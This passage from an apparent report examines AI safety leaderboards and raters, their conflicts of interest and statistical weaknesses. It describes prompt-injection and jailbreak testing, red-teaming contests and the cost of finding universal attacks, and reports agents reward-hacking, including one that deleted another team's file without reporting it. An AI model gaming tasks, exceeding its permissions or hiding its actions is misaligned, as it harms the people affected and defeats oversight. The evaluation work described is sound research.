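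In early December the tracker had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. It covers five general risk areas, which closely match the taxonomy behind the Artificial Analysis index, and four catastrophic ones: chemical weapons, biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Gray Swan writes the benchmarks itself, runs new models on them and says it publishes every result. The table shows results for three recent models. The misuse columns give the chance that a single attempt to get help with a weapon succeeds, and the cheating column gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task.

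| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Cheating | Number of results in the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.4 per cent | 2.9 per cent | 0.8 per cent | 16 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.3 per cent | 3.3 per cent | 1.1 per cent | 9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 5.7 per cent | 6.2 per cent | 8.0 per cent | 8 |

Each report lists its results separately, so a buyer can see which risk a model handles badly. But many results are missing. The two weapons benchmarks cover 54 models and the cheating benchmark only 20, so two models a buyer is comparing may have few tests in common.

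The cheating benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scoring system without properly doing the job. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the benchmark uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one run, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report it. Like Arena's Alignment Index, the benchmark records harmful conduct that a refusal rate would miss.

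OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest cheating rates. Google's Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0 and 19.5 per cent, and the four open-weight models between 16.6 and 44.1 per cent. Two proprietary models had the highest rates, xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8 per cent.

The differences near the top are much less certain than the gap between top and bottom. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 per cent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8. Its true rate could be almost as low as GPT-6.2 Sol's score or almost as high as Gemini 4 Neon's, and those two scores are also uncertain. Errors of this size could not plausibly close the gap between Gemini 3.8 Flash and any of these three models.

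### How the number of attempts changes the score

Another benchmark tests resistance to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as a web page. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, puts the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds at 94.3 per cent for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 64.7 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 2.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

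These figures depend heavily on the choice of 15. If each attack has the same independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n attacks succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Working backwards from the published figures gives a rough idea of how the same models would look after one attack or 100.

| Model | One attack (calculated) | 15 attacks (published) | 100 attacks (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
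| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 17 per cent | 94.3 per cent | almost 100 per cent |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 7 per cent | 64.7 per cent | 99.9 per cent |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.2 per cent | 2.3 per cent | 14 per cent |

Real attacks differ in strength, so the calculated columns are approximate, but they show that a rater can make any of these models look safer or more dangerous without changing the test results. A company that sells filters would gain most from publishing the largest number. Gray Swan charted the results for one, 10 and 15 attacks, which lets readers choose the figure that suits their situation.

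Journalists can still misread such figures. Faisal wrote that attackers succeeded against Nemotron "in 94.3% of 15 attempts", which would mean about 14 successes, but the calculation above implies fewer than three.

Gray Swan's publicity is more alarming than its charts. In March 2026 it announced the results of a prompt injection contest under the headline "Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know." According to Gray Swan's *Latest News*, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and "no model came out clean". That is about 21,000 attacks per model on average. Even a model that fell to one attack in 10,000 would have had an 88 per cent chance of failing at least once, so readers can learn little from the announcement about how weak the models were.

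### Competitions as a source of attacks

Gray Swan collects many of the attacks it uses from public red-teaming competitions on its own platform, which is also called Arena but is unrelated to the leaderboard company. Participants try to make models break their rules without knowing which model they face. Gray Swan has run 19 of these challenges since September 2024 and paid over $1 million in prizes. In the late November 2026 challenge, attacks succeeded on 0.3 per cent of attempts against GPT-6.1 Terra, the most resistant of 24 models, and on 11.4 per cent against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the least resistant.

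Competitions find attacks that a rater's own staff might never think of. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the most successful participant in the early contests was a lawyer from Melbourne. But the break rate also depends on who takes part. In one set of figures on the tracker, only 1,179 of 4,508 red teamers broke a model. If 1,000 more beginners had joined and failed, every model would have looked safer.

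This matters more for comparisons over time than for a ranking within one contest, where the same crowd attacks every model. In Gray Swan's first contest, in 2024, attackers broke some Chinese open models within minutes but took many hours to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that developers have since made their models much more robust, but also that fewer people now have the skill and desire to attack the best ones. Both changes would lower the break rate, but only the first means the models are safer.

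The models in the public competitions also have safeguards switched on, so a developer's filter may account for part of a proprietary model's result, as in the Artificial Analysis index. Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter argues that a business hosting an open-weight model for its own staff wants reasonable behaviour built into the model itself.

### Customers and funding

Journalists have generally described the tracker as independent. Whitehead (2026) did so in the headline *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, and Faisal called it the first "independent yardstick" on agents that cheat. The tracker is independent in the sense that no developer commissioned it. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) distinguishes second-party evaluators, who work under contract to a developer, from third-party evaluators, who do not, and notes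 grey areas between them. Gray Swan is in one of those grey areas because it does contract work for companies that it also rates without being asked.

Kahn reports that Gray Swan helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers developers findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card", the document that describes a new model's abilities and risks. Publishing a poor score for a developer's model could make it harder for Gray Swan to sell that developer its evaluations.

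Developers may also control what Gray Swan can say about the private work. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that one developer's outside testers, including Gray Swan, could publish independently after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their findings. The tracker lets Gray Swan report on released models without that review.

Gray Swan has published an independence policy for the tracker. The company says it pays for its public evaluations itself and, according to InternetUA, keeps editorial control of the results. Editorial control prevents a developer from vetoing a bad score. Self-funding is a weaker protection, because the money a company spends on public tests comes from its general income, which includes what developers pay for private tests. How much this matters depends on the share of Gray Swan's revenue that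 comes from each company it rates.

Developers also help fund the competitions. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes for a contest in October and November 2026. Sponsorship gives them no obvious way to change a score, and the prizes give attackers a reason to break the sponsors' models. But the tracker uses attacks from competitions, so the companies it rates help pay for some of the attacks it uses.

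A customer may gain a more practical advantage by training its models on the rater's findings. Gray Swan offers developers a "continuous stream of adversarial findings" for this purpose. If those findings resemble the attacks in the tracker, a customer's model should do better on the tracker than an equally careful competitor's. As with Scale AI's retraining of Nemotron, some of the improvement may apply only to the kinds of attack that the rater collects.

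The published results do not suggest a simple preference for customers. Google DeepMind is a customer, and its Gemini 3.8 Flash had the worst cheating rate. NVIDIA is working with Gray Swan on 12 more benchmarks, but one of its models was the easiest to compromise by prompt injection. Google's newest models did best on that test, ahead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. A more sensitive check would compare customers' scores with what other raters give the same models, as Baghai and Becker did for Indian companies.

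### Zico Kolter and OpenAI

The closest personal tie is with OpenAI. Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 and became chair of its safety and security committee, which can delay model releases. Kolter still chaired the committee in late 2025. A bad score for an OpenAI model would also reflect on the committee's decisions, so Kolter had a personal stake in the result in addition to Gray Swan's commercial one.

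OpenAI had the lowest cheating rate in the tracker's first results, at 0.8 per cent. No public evidence indicates that Kolter influenced this result, and a little leniency could hardly explain how far it is below most rivals' rates. But readers cannot fully check the result because the test items are private. A rater with ties to OpenAI could have someone without such ties decide which OpenAI results to publish and how to resolve disputed ones.

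Gray Swan applied a strict standard to another adviser, Dan Hendrycks, in July 2024. Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, a sponsor of SB-1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models that included auditing requirements. Critics could suspect that he would profit if the bill created demand for Gray Swan's services. Gray Swan (2024) announced that he would give up all equity in the company "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. Two weeks later Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, joined the board of OpenAI, a company Gray Swan rates. A co-founder who runs research is harder to separate from a company than an adviser is, but Kolter's board seat creates at least as strong an appearance of a conflict.

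In the same statement, Gray Swan wrote, "We are not and will not be an AI compliance auditing company". The governor vetoed SB-1047 that September, but other rules have since increased demand for outside evidence of safety. Gray Swan now offers developers in regulated fields documentation that "satisfies regulators and auditors". This does not strictly break the promise, because Gray Swan can sell evidence to a company under audit without being the auditor. But Gray Swan's income now depends more on regulation than the statement suggested, and a law requiring outside testing could bring it new customers.

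### When a rater scores its own remedy

Gray Swan's products include Agent Shield, a filter it advertised in 2025 as blocking 99.98 per cent of attacks, and Shade, which tests a customer's system automatically. Gray Swan says it updates the more advanced version of the filter with discoveries from its competitions. An attack found in a competition can therefore lower a model's public score and also improve the filter that Gray Swan sells to protect models.

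The tracker also appears to score Gray Swan's own work. On 2 December 2026, the day after the tracker's launch, Gray Swan added prompt injection results for an entry called "Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Gray Swan Cygnet)". Cygnet is the name Gray Swan gave in 2024 to models it had made more resistant to attack, so this entry is probably a protected version of the NVIDIA model that had scored worst on the same benchmark.

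Gray Swan wrote the test, held its secret questions and supplied the treatment being tested. Its staff would have an advantage even without training on the questions, because they know what kinds of attack the test contains and what counts as a success. The company did label the entry with its own name, and comparing a model before and after treatment can be useful. Drug companies also test their own products, but regulators require them to register the trial and describe the outcome measures in advance. A fairer test of Cygnet would use attacks that an outside team had collected and never shown to Gray Swan.

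### What secret test items protect

Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private so that they do not end up in training data and inflate scores, as Arena's prompts did in the experiment with Cohere's model. Secrecy is also useful for tests about chemical and biological weapons, because publishing successful attacks would help people who want to misuse a model.

However, keeping the questions secret works less well for proprietary models than for open-weight ones. A rater can run an open-weight model on its own machines, so the developer never sees the questions. It usually tests a proprietary model through the developer's own service, which receives every prompt. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping the prompts, but outsiders cannot easily verify compliance. Secret questions may therefore give developers of proprietary models a small advantage.

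Secrecy also prevents replication. Gray Swan releases its data for each model and environment for free, so others can check the averages and draw their own charts. But they cannot check whether a question is ambiguous, whether a supposedly dangerous answer would help anyone, or whether the questions happen to suit one developer's style. An error in the questions may go unnoticed for years, and every copy of the results will repeat it.

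The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* recommends balancing transparency against the need to keep tests effective. A rater can do this by publishing old questions when it replaces them, or by letting an outside expert inspect a random sample under a confidentiality agreement. If the expert checked 50 randomly chosen questions and found no wrong grades, readers could be about 95 per cent confident that no more than 6 per cent of the whole set were wrongly graded. This check would be far cheaper than repeating the benchmark and would not reveal any questions to developers.

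### F5's security index

F5, which sells network and application security, bought the AI security company CalypsoAI in 2025 for $180 million and took over its leaderboard. F5 also sells filters and automated attack testing for AI, so it has the same interest as Gray Swan in showing that models need protection.

The leaderboard's main score, CASI, runs from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more secure models. It takes into account the share of attacks that succeed, how much harm they could do, and how difficult they were. Difficulty is included on the reasoning that a model that can be broken by a plain request is less secure than one that can be broken only by an elaborate attack. This is sensible, because far more people can make a plain request.

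But somebody has to decide how much difficulty counts. Suppose two models each face 100 simple and 100 complex attacks. Model X falls to 2 simple attacks and 30 complex ones, while model Y falls to 10 of each. On a plain count Y is safer, with 20 failures against 32. If each failure against a simple attack counts k times as much as one against a complex attack, X is safer whenever

2k + 30 < 10k + 10

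which means that k is greater than 2.5. A rater that chose 2 would put Y first, and one that chose 3 would put X first. A description of the ingredients is not enough to check such a ranking; readers need the weights and the separate results.

### Enkrypt AI's rating formula

Enkrypt AI sells filters and red teaming. It also runs a leaderboard, for which it tests models for problems such as bias, toxic language and malicious code. In January 2025 it announced that DeepSeek's R1 model was 11 times as likely as OpenAI's o1 to produce harmful output, and its chief executive called safeguards such as filters and continuous monitoring essential. The finding may have been correct, but Enkrypt had a commercial interest in it because it sold such safeguards.

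Enkrypt has turned its risk scores into ratings with a simple rule:

rating = 5 − 0.08 × risk score

| Risk score | Rating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 3.4 |
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 62.5 | 0.0 |
| 100 | −3.0 |

The rating adds no information to the risk score, and it can make a result look better or more exact than it is. If the risk score is the percentage of attacks that succeed, a model that fails one attack in ten gets 4.2 out of 5. The rule also gives negative ratings for risk scores above 62.5. If the scale is meant to stop at zero, all of those models would have to be rated zero, even though their risk scores differ.

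Ratings given to two decimal places also imply more precision than the tests provide. Suppose a model fails 100 of 500 tests, giving it a risk score of 20 and a rating of 3.40. If the tests are a random sample of possible attacks, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the risk score is about 16.5 to 23.5, which corresponds to ratings from 3.12 to 3.68. Two models tested this way would need ratings about 0.4 apart before a buyer could be reasonably sure that one was safer, so a difference such as 3.40 versus 3.32 could easily be due to chance.

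Averaging can hide larger differences. In this invented example, the risk score is the plain average of four tests.

| Model | Bias | Toxic language | Malicious code | Weapons | Risk score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 3.4 |
| N | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 20 | 3.4 |

The formula gives both models the same rating, even though Model N would suit a business that needed polite answers very well and would be a very poor choice for a public service that anybody could ask about weapons.

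### RiskRubric's letter grades

The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit industry body, developed RiskRubric (launched in September 2025) with Noma Security, Haize Labs and Harmonic Security. Noma sells security for AI systems, Haize Labs sells testing, and Harmonic sells tools that stop employees from giving confidential data to AI services. Having several partners makes it harder for one company to shape the ratings around its own product, but all three companies would still gain if buyers became more worried about AI.

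RiskRubric grades models from A to F on transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation. This mix suits a company choosing a supplier, which may care about all six, but it has weaker construct validity as a measure of safety. A developer can improve its transparency grade by publishing better documents without changing the model, and a well-known developer's reputation may be better or worse than its latest model deserves.

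An overall grade also lets strength in one area offset weakness in another. If the six areas counted equally, a model with 95 out of 100 in five of them and 45 in security would average almost 87, a B on many grading scales. A buyer planning to connect the model to its customers' records would do better to look at the security grade alone.

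## Safety ratings from nonprofit organisations

Nonprofit raters avoid the most direct of these commercial pressures, because they do not sell filters and the companies they rate do not pay for the rating. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit founded in 2014, grades AI developers on their conduct. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit founded in Berkeley, California, ranks AI models by how much it would cost an attacker to defeat their safeguards. Neither asks for a developer's consent before publishing, so a developer cannot seek out a more lenient rater or keep a bad rating private. But both organisations want developers to behave differently, and their donors presumably do too.

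### How the AI Safety Index works

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July 2026 and covers nine companies. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4), and information sharing (10). Existential safety means preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. The evidence came from company documents, benchmark results, news reports and a 35-question survey of the companies.

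Seven outside experts graded the companies, each only in domains within their expertise. They had a written description of what each grade required but no fixed weights for the indicators, so reviewers could disagree about whether a serious incident mattered more than several good benchmark results. The institute converted the letters to numbers (A is 4.0, C is 2.0 and F is 0) and averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain. It then averaged the six domains, so the four indicators of existential safety together count for as much as the ten on information sharing.

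| Company | Score | Published grade | Grade if rounded to the nearest | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D− | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No |

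The published letter grades are consistent with rounding down. If the institute had rounded to the nearest grade, one company would have failed instead of three, and Anthropic would have received a B−. OpenAI's fall from the C+ it received in the previous edition depends on a difference of 0.02 points, and the report gives the company a C in its scorecard but a C+ in its text. The numerical scores are more informative than the letters, but newspapers mostly reported the letters.

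The order of the first four companies is much more robust, and would be the same under almost any set of domain weights. In every domain, Anthropic's letter grade was at least as good as OpenAI's, OpenAI's was at least as good as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's was better than Meta's.

Readers cannot tell how much the reviewers disagreed, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Suppose four reviewers graded each domain and their grades for a company had a standard deviation of 0.7, the difference between a B and a C+. If their errors were independent across domains, the gap between two companies' overall scores would have a standard error of about 0.2. OpenAI's lead of 0.27 over Google DeepMind could then easily be due to the choice of reviewers, but Google DeepMind's lead of 0.69 over Meta would be too large for that to be likely. The institute could publish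 the spread of grades in each domain without naming any reviewer.

Comparisons with earlier editions also need care. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, but it had failed to answer the survey for the first time since the first edition. The institute had also replaced one member of the panel and added indicators on major safety incidents and military use. xAI may well have behaved worse, but its fall also reflects less disclosure and changes to the assessment.

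### A campaigner as rater

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for the kind of regulation that bad safety grades seem to justify. In early 2026 it announced a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI rules across the United States. Fortune (2025) reported that the institute had recruited public figures to sign a statement opposing work that could lead to superintelligence, and that its president, Max Tegmark, wanted "an FDA for AI" that would require companies to prove their models safe before selling them.

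One indicator in the index records whether a company has endorsed that statement, and another records whether it answered the institute's survey. If reviewers weighted the ten information-sharing indicators equally, these two would make up a thirtieth of the overall grade, or about 0.13 points. That is too little to change the order of the top four companies, but it could have decided fifth place. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, while Alibaba Cloud did neither and finished 0.01 points behind.

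Giving existential safety its own domain had a larger effect. The institute acknowledges that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address existential safety. In that domain, six companies got an F and the best grade was a D+. Without it, Anthropic's score would rise to about 2.9, but the top four companies would stay in the same order. Someone who thinks the institute exaggerates existential risk can therefore reject its grades as too harsh but still accept most of its ranking.

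The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the panel consists of researchers and advocates who share significant concerns about advanced AI. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs an organisation that lobbies for AI regulation, and another, David Krueger, initiated a well-known statement on the risk of extinction from AI. People who know enough to grade existential safety usually have public opinions about it, so a panel without such opinions would be hard to find. The institute could include a few experts who consider the risk small, which would show how far the low grades depend on the reviewers' beliefs.

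### Dependence on disclosure

The five companies that answered the survey received the five highest scores. Answering probably helped, because Google DeepMind and Meta used the survey to supply details of whistleblowing policies they had not published. But a company with good practices also has more reason to answer, so the pattern does not show how much of the difference in scores came from disclosure.

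Candour can also lower a company's score. OpenAI was the only company to explain how its outside testing related to its internal use of new models. It said that testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use. The report criticised this and told OpenAI to assess risks earlier. A company that said nothing about its timing avoided that criticism, even if its practice was worse.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, cannot verify companies' claims, and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It left out spending on protecting models from theft because companies rarely disclose it. The index therefore has better construct validity as a measure of documented safety practices than as a measure of safety.

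### Mistral's objection

Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, came last in its first appearance. It told Axios that the approach penalises open-source efforts like its own, because "enterprises decide how they're fine-tuned and deployed" and can add the controls they need. Tegmark replied that the institute had "reached out many, many times" but got no response to its survey, according to *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*, an AFP report published by eNCA.

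In his reply, Tegmark explains why the institute lacked information about Mistral, but he doesn't address whether the criteria suit open models. Some criteria do not suit them. For example, one indicator measures whether a developer prevents customers from removing safeguards by further training, but preventing this is nearly impossible once anyone can download the model.

Most of Mistral's low marks have causes other than its release of open models. It had not published a whistleblowing policy or the safety framework it promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. A company can publish both documents whether its models are open or closed. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release open models, and each got a C− for current harms, while Mistral got an F. A C− in that category would have raised Mistral's overall score to about 0.6 at most, which is still a failing grade.

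In *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026), Tegmark and Sabina Nong, who led the work of collecting evidence, warned against reading the ranking as a contest between open and closed models. They noted that xAI, which keeps its best models closed, scored close to DeepSeek, whose best models are open.

Mistral also described open models as "independently scrutinized". Outsiders can test a model they have downloaded, but they learn little about how the company works. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gave the company zero for disclosing how it acquires training data, a subject Mistral says it does not discuss.

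### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI tests models directly, so it needs far less information from their developers. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues ran the same 1,500 attacks against the safeguards of four companies' flagship models (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Each attack combined known techniques. The researchers generated 1,000 of the combinations at random, and one experienced specialist chose the other 500. The requests asked for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosives, or cyberattacks. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75 per cent of the 72 requests in any one of these five areas.

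| Model | Universal attacks among 1,000 random ones | Universal attacks among 500 chosen by the specialist | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

Chance could not plausibly explain these differences. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate of random attacks is about 50 to 80 per 1,000 for Grok and 11 to 28 for Gemini. None of the random attacks tested on the other two models worked, but the interval for each is zero to about 4 per 1,000, so a few might.

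The $14,000 figure for Claude and GPT is a statistical lower limit, not the actual cost of defeating them. The search found nothing, and a longer search with the same result would have raised the figure. The true cost could be much higher, or there may be no universal attack of this kind. All the figures assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. They are useful for comparing models, but they do not show what a real attacker would pay or what price would deter one.

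The specialist's results show that the cost depends heavily on skill. Random search succeeded in 6 per cent of its attacks on Grok and 2 per cent on Gemini, while the specialist succeeded in 77 and 46 per cent. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which are often more powerful. Its launch article, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), therefore calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

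The software that judged whether each attack had succeeded adds further uncertainty. FAR.AI's staff checked 600 responses by hand and found that the software had missed 33 per cent of the successes in biology and 11 per cent in cybersecurity. At the biology rate, even an attack that always worked would score only 67 per cent, too low to count as universal. The software must have missed a smaller share of some attacks' successes, because ten of the specialist's attacks counted as universal in biology against an earlier model, Grok 4.3. Even so, finding no universal attacks in biology is weaker evidence of safety than finding none in cybersecurity.

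The software also missed a quarter of the successes against Gemini, more than for any other model, so Gemini's safeguards may be weaker than its score suggests. Timm and colleagues compared the error rates across models and concluded that the errors did not affect the ranking. Gemini's answers also had a much lower length limit than the others, but this cut off fewer than one answer in a thousand.

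The judges checked whether answers contained relevant, usable instructions but not whether those instructions were accurate, so the leaderboard measures how well safeguards stop such answers, not how much harm the answers would enable. The results also apply only to the versions tested. Grok 4.5 resisted the biological attacks that had worked on Grok 4.3 but did no better in the other four areas. All four companies have since released newer models.

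### FAR.AI's funding and disclosure policy

FAR.AI relies mainly on philanthropy, but it also does paid consulting for AI developers. According to its policy page, *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI caps its combined income from all for-profit developers at 10 per cent of annual revenue. This cap is stricter than the single-client thresholds used in other fields. Losing one developer's contracts over a bad score would therefore cause FAR.AI only limited financial damage.

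The policy lets FAR.AI sign non-disclosure agreements, so FAR.AI often cannot discuss its tests of unreleased models. But it promises never to accept a contract that limits what it can say about public models, and says it has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish. It may withhold a finding to prevent clear harm, such as when a weakness is not yet fixed, but not to protect a company from competition. FAR.AI also promises to disclose what share of its revenue comes from developers and to say when paid work has informed its research. Disclosing the share from each developer would be more useful, because readers could then compare clients' scores with those of other companies.

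FAR.AI's public leaderboard report leaves out details that would help attackers. Before publication, FAR.AI sent the companies an unredacted version for factual corrections. Governments, developers and established security researchers can also request that version, which makes independent checks easier than for Gray Swan's secret questions.

### Conduct and safeguards

A rating of a company cannot replace a rating of its model. For example, the institute ranked Google DeepMind third of nine companies and gave it a C for its safety framework, while FAR.AI could defeat its model's safeguards for under $300. These results are compatible because a company's practices, such as how well it documents risk assessments or treats whistleblowers, don't determine how well its model is defended.

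Government buyers choosing a model for public use would learn more from FAR.AI's test, at least about deliberate misuse. They would learn nothing from it about an agent that deletes files or about what a developer does with unreleased models. The developer's conduct matters more for those risks, and evaluators who work inside developers can see far more of it than the institute can.

### Pressures that remain without fees

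The Future of Life Institute has unusual financial independence. Its *Finances* page says that it takes no donations from Big Tech and that part of an unconditional 2021 gift from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, serves as an endowment. According to InfluenceWatch, a partisan watchdog site, the institute's other income in 2023 was only $624,714, of which one person gave $600,000. Elon Musk, who later founded xAI, paid for the institute's first grant programme, but xAI's failing grade shows no sign of favouritism.

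Even Buterin now has little influence over the institute. *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*, published by the cryptocurrency exchange BingX, reports that he is no longer closely aligned with the institute and objects to its shift towards political advocacy. He had expected it to raise at most $25 million from his gift, but it raised about $500 million. Such an endowment protects a rater from donors who dislike its findings, but donors also cannot easily correct a rater that becomes careless or partisan.

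FAR.AI has not publicly described any comparable protection, and a nonprofit that must keep raising money for work on AI risk may find alarming results more useful than reassuring ones. The launch article calls its findings "very alarming", but it also reports plainly that two of the four models withstood every attack and that the others could improve by adopting defences their competitors already use.

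Both raters also gain influence if others adopt their standards. FAR.AI published a minimum standard for safeguards alongside its leaderboard and suggested that governments could require it when they buy AI. Tegmark told Axios that the institute's survey was already affecting discussions inside companies and that growing participation showed they cared. A rater has some reason not to drive companies away if it values their participation, and campaigning for regulation gives it some reason not to report that companies are doing well without it.

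Developers still have some leverage over these raters because they control access. They can leave the institute's survey unanswered, as four did. FAR.AI tests models through the developers' own services, so a developer could in principle close its accounts or strengthen the filters only against its prompts. Both raters also cover fewer companies or models than the commercial leaderboards do. FAR.AI considered it too expensive to run all 1,500 attacks on the full set of requests for even four models, so it tested most attacks on only a small sample of requests.

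## Whether AI safety ratings agree and whether they predict harm

AI buyers have plenty of leaderboards to consult, but the results are hard to compare because raters seldom test the same version of a model at the same time and often define safety differently. Agreement between raters is only a first check, since they can all be wrong. A better test is whether models with poor safety scores go on to cause more harm than models with good ones.

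### Models on more than one leaderboard

F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* lists the ten models that score highest on F5's tests of resistance to attack. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* includes an index that grades models on four equally weighted dimensions, which draw on the EU's AI Act, European human rights rulings and the group's own protocols. The table compares three of these results with results from raters covered in earlier sections.

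| Model | One rating | Another rating |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | F5: third, 93.3 out of 100 | Gray Swan: cheated in 50.9 per cent of runs, the second-highest rate of 20 models |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | F5: eighth, 92.0 out of 100 | Gray Swan: cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | EuroSafeAI: eighth, B ("Good") | FAR.AI: third of four, defeated for under $300 |

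F5 rates Grok slightly above Claude, but Grok cheated about 12 times as often as Claude in Gray Swan's test. Both results may be correct, since a model can resist attackers well and still cheat when nobody is attacking it.

These results do not justify calculating a rank correlation, which runs from 1 (identical orderings) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (reversed). With two models in common, it could only be 1 or −1. F5 also tested Grok and Claude at particular reasoning settings, which Gray Swan may not have used, and F5's top ten leaves out every weak model. Treating Claude Fable 5, which FAR.AI tested, and Claude Fable 5.1, which F5 lists, as the same model would not help, because a new version can be much harder to attack than the last, as Grok 4.5 was in biology.

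Even seven models are too few to tell whether two safety tests are correlated. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared a test of whether models carry out harmful tasks with a test of whether they recognise harmless behaviour as harmless. The rank correlation was −0.64 among the first seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but 0.02 among 18 models. If seven models were ranked at random, a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.64 would occur about one time in seven.

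A better comparison may soon be possible between the Artificial Analysis index, which covers 56 models, and Gray Swan's two weapons benchmarks, which cover 54 each. The two ratings came out on the same day, and nobody appears to have published a correlation between them yet. Because Gray Swan was a partner in the taxonomy behind the index, agreement between them would be weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected raters.

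### What ESG raters disagree about

Raters of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) records also disagree. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six raters' scores for the same 924 companies to measure where the disagreement comes from. The correlation between two raters averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, compared with 0.99 for credit ratings from different agencies.

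Berg and colleagues sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated how each rater combined them, which let them divide the disagreement into three parts. Differences in scope accounted for 38 per cent, as when one rater counts lobbying and another leaves it out. Differences in measurement accounted for 56 per cent, as when two raters both assess labour practices but one looks at staff turnover and the other at court cases. Differences in the weights raters gave to each category accounted for the remaining 6 per cent.

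If AI ratings behave like ESG ratings, agreeing on a definition of safety would remove little more than a third of the disagreement. Weights have a small effect on average, but they can still determine which of two closely matched models ranks first, as in the Artificial Analysis example.

The ESG study also found a halo effect. A rater that gave a company a high score in one category tended to give it high scores in the others, and this explained 15 per cent of the variation in category scores. Human reviewers of AI companies could have the same bias. In the Future of Life Institute's index, the top four companies finished in almost the same order in every domain. This may reflect either real differences between the companies or reviewers' general opinions of them. The institute limits the problem by having each expert grade only some domains.

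Credit raters agree much more closely than ESG raters, partly because they assess something more clearly defined, the chance of default. But raters that agree can still be wrong. Before 2008, Moody's and S&P both gave AAA grades to mortgage securities that later defaulted in large numbers.

### Disagreement between AI safety tests

No study seems to have divided disagreement between AI raters in this way. But several teams have run the same models through many safety tests, which removes differences in version and date.

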